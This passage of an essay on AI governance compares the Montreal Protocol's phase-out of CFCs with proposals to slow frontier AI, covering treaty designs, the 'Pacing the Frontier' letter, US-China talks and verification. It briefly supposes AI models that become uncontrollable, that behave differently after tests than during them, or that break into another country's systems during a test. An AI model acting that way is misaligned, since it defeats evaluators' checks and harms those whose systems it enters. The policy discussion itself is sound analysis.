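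Drawing on work by the economist Scott Barrett, Jehn explains in a discussion of climate talks that countries can solve this kind of problem when they all know where the danger begins, because each then has good reason to stay on the safe side as long as the others do. When the threshold is unknown, each country is tempted to assume the one that suits it best. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI becomes uncontrollable somewhere between 10 and 100 times today's training computation. Every developer would want to believe the threshold was 100, and one that stopped at 10 would fall behind its competitors to avoid a danger that might not exist at that level.

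The Montreal Protocol limited trade with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join. Jehn notes that such limits are hard to copy for climate because fossil carbon goes into almost everything. They should be easier to copy for AI, since training depends on advanced chips and large data centres, which are few and hard to hide. Members could refuse to sell chips or cloud computing to countries that didn't join. But the United States has restricted chip sales to China for years, so this threat would work less well on China, which has already been learning to do without those chips.

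Developers could also agree on limits privately, but American competition law may stop them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly do good. CFC makers pooled their toxicity tests, but a joint decision to sell less of a product, or to improve it more slowly, looks much more like collusion.

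### Who treats Montreal as a model for AI?

The boldest proposal to use the CFC precedent came in 2023, when Hausenloy and colleagues called for MAGIC, an international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Cloud companies would keep everyone else below a computing limit, which they suggested setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues cited the move from CFCs to "safer HFC technology" as evidence that countries can restrict a dangerous technology together.

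The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed governments only to halving CFCs, and HFCs later needed limits of their own because they warm the climate. DuPont and ICI made the substitutes and profited from them, whereas MAGIC would give one laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI and shut companies out of their most valuable work. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside political feasibility, the question on which the CFC precedent would have been most useful. Miotti has since gone further. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to ban superintelligence without "waiting for another warning shot".

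Other papers draw less from the Montreal Protocol. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits the protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope, and discusses giving advanced AI its own track at international summits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and help for countries that would lose out. It also warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate competitive effects.

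Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with a similar logic to the Montreal Protocol, though they don't base their argument on it. Under their conditional treaty, developers could train models above a threshold only under audit, and a network of government institutes could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. This would turn the companies' conditional pledges into law, and the companies would no longer decide whether to pause. The treaty would have to include the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues think that trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising incentives to join.

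Finke points out that an AI treaty, unlike the Montreal Protocol, would need to say when its limits end. Nobody wanted CFCs back once there were substitutes, but countries that limit AI will want to resume development as soon as it's safe. Companies will push hard to meet whatever condition the treaty sets, whether or not the danger has passed. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including Montreal, gives criteria for ending the treaty altogether. He suggests a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely continue. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest large AI data centre took to build.

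### Was ozone just an easy problem?

When Dlal marked the Montreal Protocol's anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, someone replied that ozone was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was concentrated, there were few factories, and substitution was simple. On this view, people who cite the treaty as a reason for hope about AI or climate are generalising from a very unusual case.

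Another reply was that phasing out CFCs still took a joint decision. The same person added that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading companies in one country, so pausing them for a while wouldn't be that hard. The claim about one country was more persuasive then than it is now.

Replacing CFCs looks "very easy" partly in hindsight. In 1987 the main substitutes weren't yet on sale, and many problems look easier after engineers have worked on them to a deadline. But the sceptic is right about the structure of the problem. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that Montreal could be a blueprint for climate policy, because the costs of cutting CFCs were spread thinly over many users, while those of cutting emissions would fall heavily on particular industries. The costs of slowing AI would fall heavily on a few companies and everyone would share the benefits, so by their test AI looks more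 like climate.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI's nearest parallel to DuPont's 1986 statement is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

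The letter had 1,134 signatories by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior people at Google. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

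The signatories were franker about the risks than DuPont, which said in 1986 that CFCs posed no immediate hazard, but they asked for less. DuPont supported a limit on worldwide emissions, while the signatories asked for the means to impose a limit someday, and their letter commits companies to nothing. Their request is closer to the Vienna Convention, under which governments cooperated on research before they were ready to make cuts. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but commented that he would also like companies to start designing these mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

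Axios reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed with the White House the need to slow down. OpenAI's involvement makes the letter weaker evidence of what staff would say on their own. But it strengthens the evidence that OpenAI could accept the letter's requests, which matters more for a treaty.

Amodei's September essay comes closer to DuPont's position because he says outright that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though he doesn't want them to stop training. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits on speed among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed only to the evaluators. The limits would need government support, partly for legal reasons.

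Amodei also explains that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one would behave. He wants to build AI more slowly while researchers study the risks. That is a better offer than the CFC makers' request to keep selling while scientists studied the problem, provided that somebody holds the AI companies to it.

Lexie White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other large developers backed the essay, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely anyway.

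### Where governments stand

The United States and China are discussing AI, but not yet limits on it. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

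This falls short even of the Vienna Convention, but a channel for reporting incidents could still be useful. If a Chinese model broke into American systems during a test, or an American model broke into Chinese ones, the affected government would need to know quickly that it wasn't an attack.

Military value is the largest difference from CFCs. The US armed forces could accept any replacement for CFC solvents and halons that worked, even if it was no better than the Soviet Union's. AI is valuable to an army largely because it may be better than the enemy's, so a country that slows down gives up some military advantage unless its rival slows down too. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says that an earlier essay by Amodei portrays AI as a strategic weapon of states. China has reportedly called American talk of pacing a "Cold War tactic", a description in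 the title of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei's wish to preserve the American lead while slowing down gives Chinese officials some reason to think so.

In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Checking compliance would be very hard, since an inspector can't tell from outside whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it.

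Checking a limit on training is somewhat easier. Scholefield and colleagues list customs records of chip sales, satellite and infrared images of data centres, electricity use and on-site inspections. These can show that a data centre exists and is busy, but they usually can't show what it's computing. Finke assumes that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which seems a weak guarantee when a country suspects its rival of cheating.

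Leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint in September. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed their call in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), but wanted practical solutions. UN members have committed to an independent scientific panel on AI, which could help countries agree on the facts. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that the General Assembly go further and start a process on verification, so that the rules don't come only from Amodei's democratic coalition. A UN process would be more legitimate, but the two countries that matter most could stall it. Montreal's example suggests starting with the main producers and making it costly for others to stay out.

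### What could replace a dangerous model?

After governments phased out cheap CFCs, customers could afford the more expensive substitutes. If refrigerant makes up 1% of a refrigerator's price (an invented figure), a substitute that costs five times as much adds 4% to that price. By comparison, OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Customers could afford a safety cost of that size, especially if every developer had to pay it.

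Monitoring a model doesn't change the model itself, much as fixing leaks in a refrigerator doesn't change the fact that it runs on CFC-12. Companies could also sell narrower systems for jobs like medical imaging or predicting the shapes of proteins. These are useful and easier to control, but they don't replace a general model that can write both software and contracts.

A true substitute for ordinary AI models would do the same work and be safe by design. Hausenloy and colleagues describe several designs, such as systems that imitate the way people reason and so have predictable limits. They admit that these designs can't compete with ordinary models that have more computing power, a handicap that AI researchers call a "safety tax". Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose proposal Finke discusses, want to extract the algorithms from a trained network and prove mathematically that they meet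 safety requirements. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that some research into substitutes could backfire, because a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could also make the largest models even more powerful.

If one company did find such a design, it would quickly acquire an interest in a law that required safety by design, just as DuPont gained from limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe's "coalitions of the green and the greedy" could then form around the company. Its rivals would suspect a trick, as European producers did in 1986. Regulators would have to check the claim themselves, because two AI models that behave equally well in tests may behave differently afterwards, whereas a chemist can tell HFC-134a from CFC-12 in an afternoon.

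Governments can regulate a product before a substitute is ready. DuPont stopped its research on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when no law was expected, and resumed it when one was. A government could similarly announce that after a certain date, companies may train only models that meet a stated safety standard. But when DuPont resumed its research, it already had candidate compounds and could tell regulators that mass production would take about five years. No AI developer can yet give a similar estimate for models that would meet such a standard.
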